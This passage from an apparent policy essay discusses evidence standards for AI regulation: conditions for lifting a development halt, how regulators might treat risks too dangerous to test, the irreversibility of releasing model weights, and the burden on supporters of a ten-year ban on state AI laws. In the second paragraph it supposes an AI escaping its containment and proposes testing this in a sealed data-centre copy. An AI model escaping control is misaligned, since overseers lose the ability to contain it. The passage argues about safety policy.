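- trials showing that inspectors could detect serious cheating
- a published condition for lifting the halt
- an expiry date, unless the legislature votes to renew it

The demand for realistic tests may be impossible to meet. Uuk and colleagues point out that nobody can responsibly give an AI a real chance to escape to see whether it would. They recommend that regulators expect different amounts of evidence for different kinds of risk. This is reasonable, because otherwise a risk could go unregulated just because it was too dangerous to test. But if regulators accepted weaker evidence for every claim that was hard to test, people would have a reason to make untestable claims. Regulators can limit this problem by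 accepting weaker evidence mainly for cheap or reversible measures. Supporters of a long halt who can't offer a full test should have to offer the nearest safe one, such as letting an AI try to escape from a sealed copy of a real data centre.

Allowing something can be irreversible too. A government can lift a three-month delay on releasing a model's weights, but it can't recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. This is a reason to accept less evidence for a short delay than for a permanent ban. The reason is weaker if another developer is about to release a similar model, since the delay would add little safety.

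Optimists should meet the same burden when their own policies are hard to undo. A law that stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years would rest on a contested belief that companies or the federal government would deal with any serious danger. If that belief proved wrong in the second year, states would have to wait eight more years or persuade Congress to repeal the law. Its supporters should therefore have to say what evidence would justify repealing it early, and who would collect that evidence.
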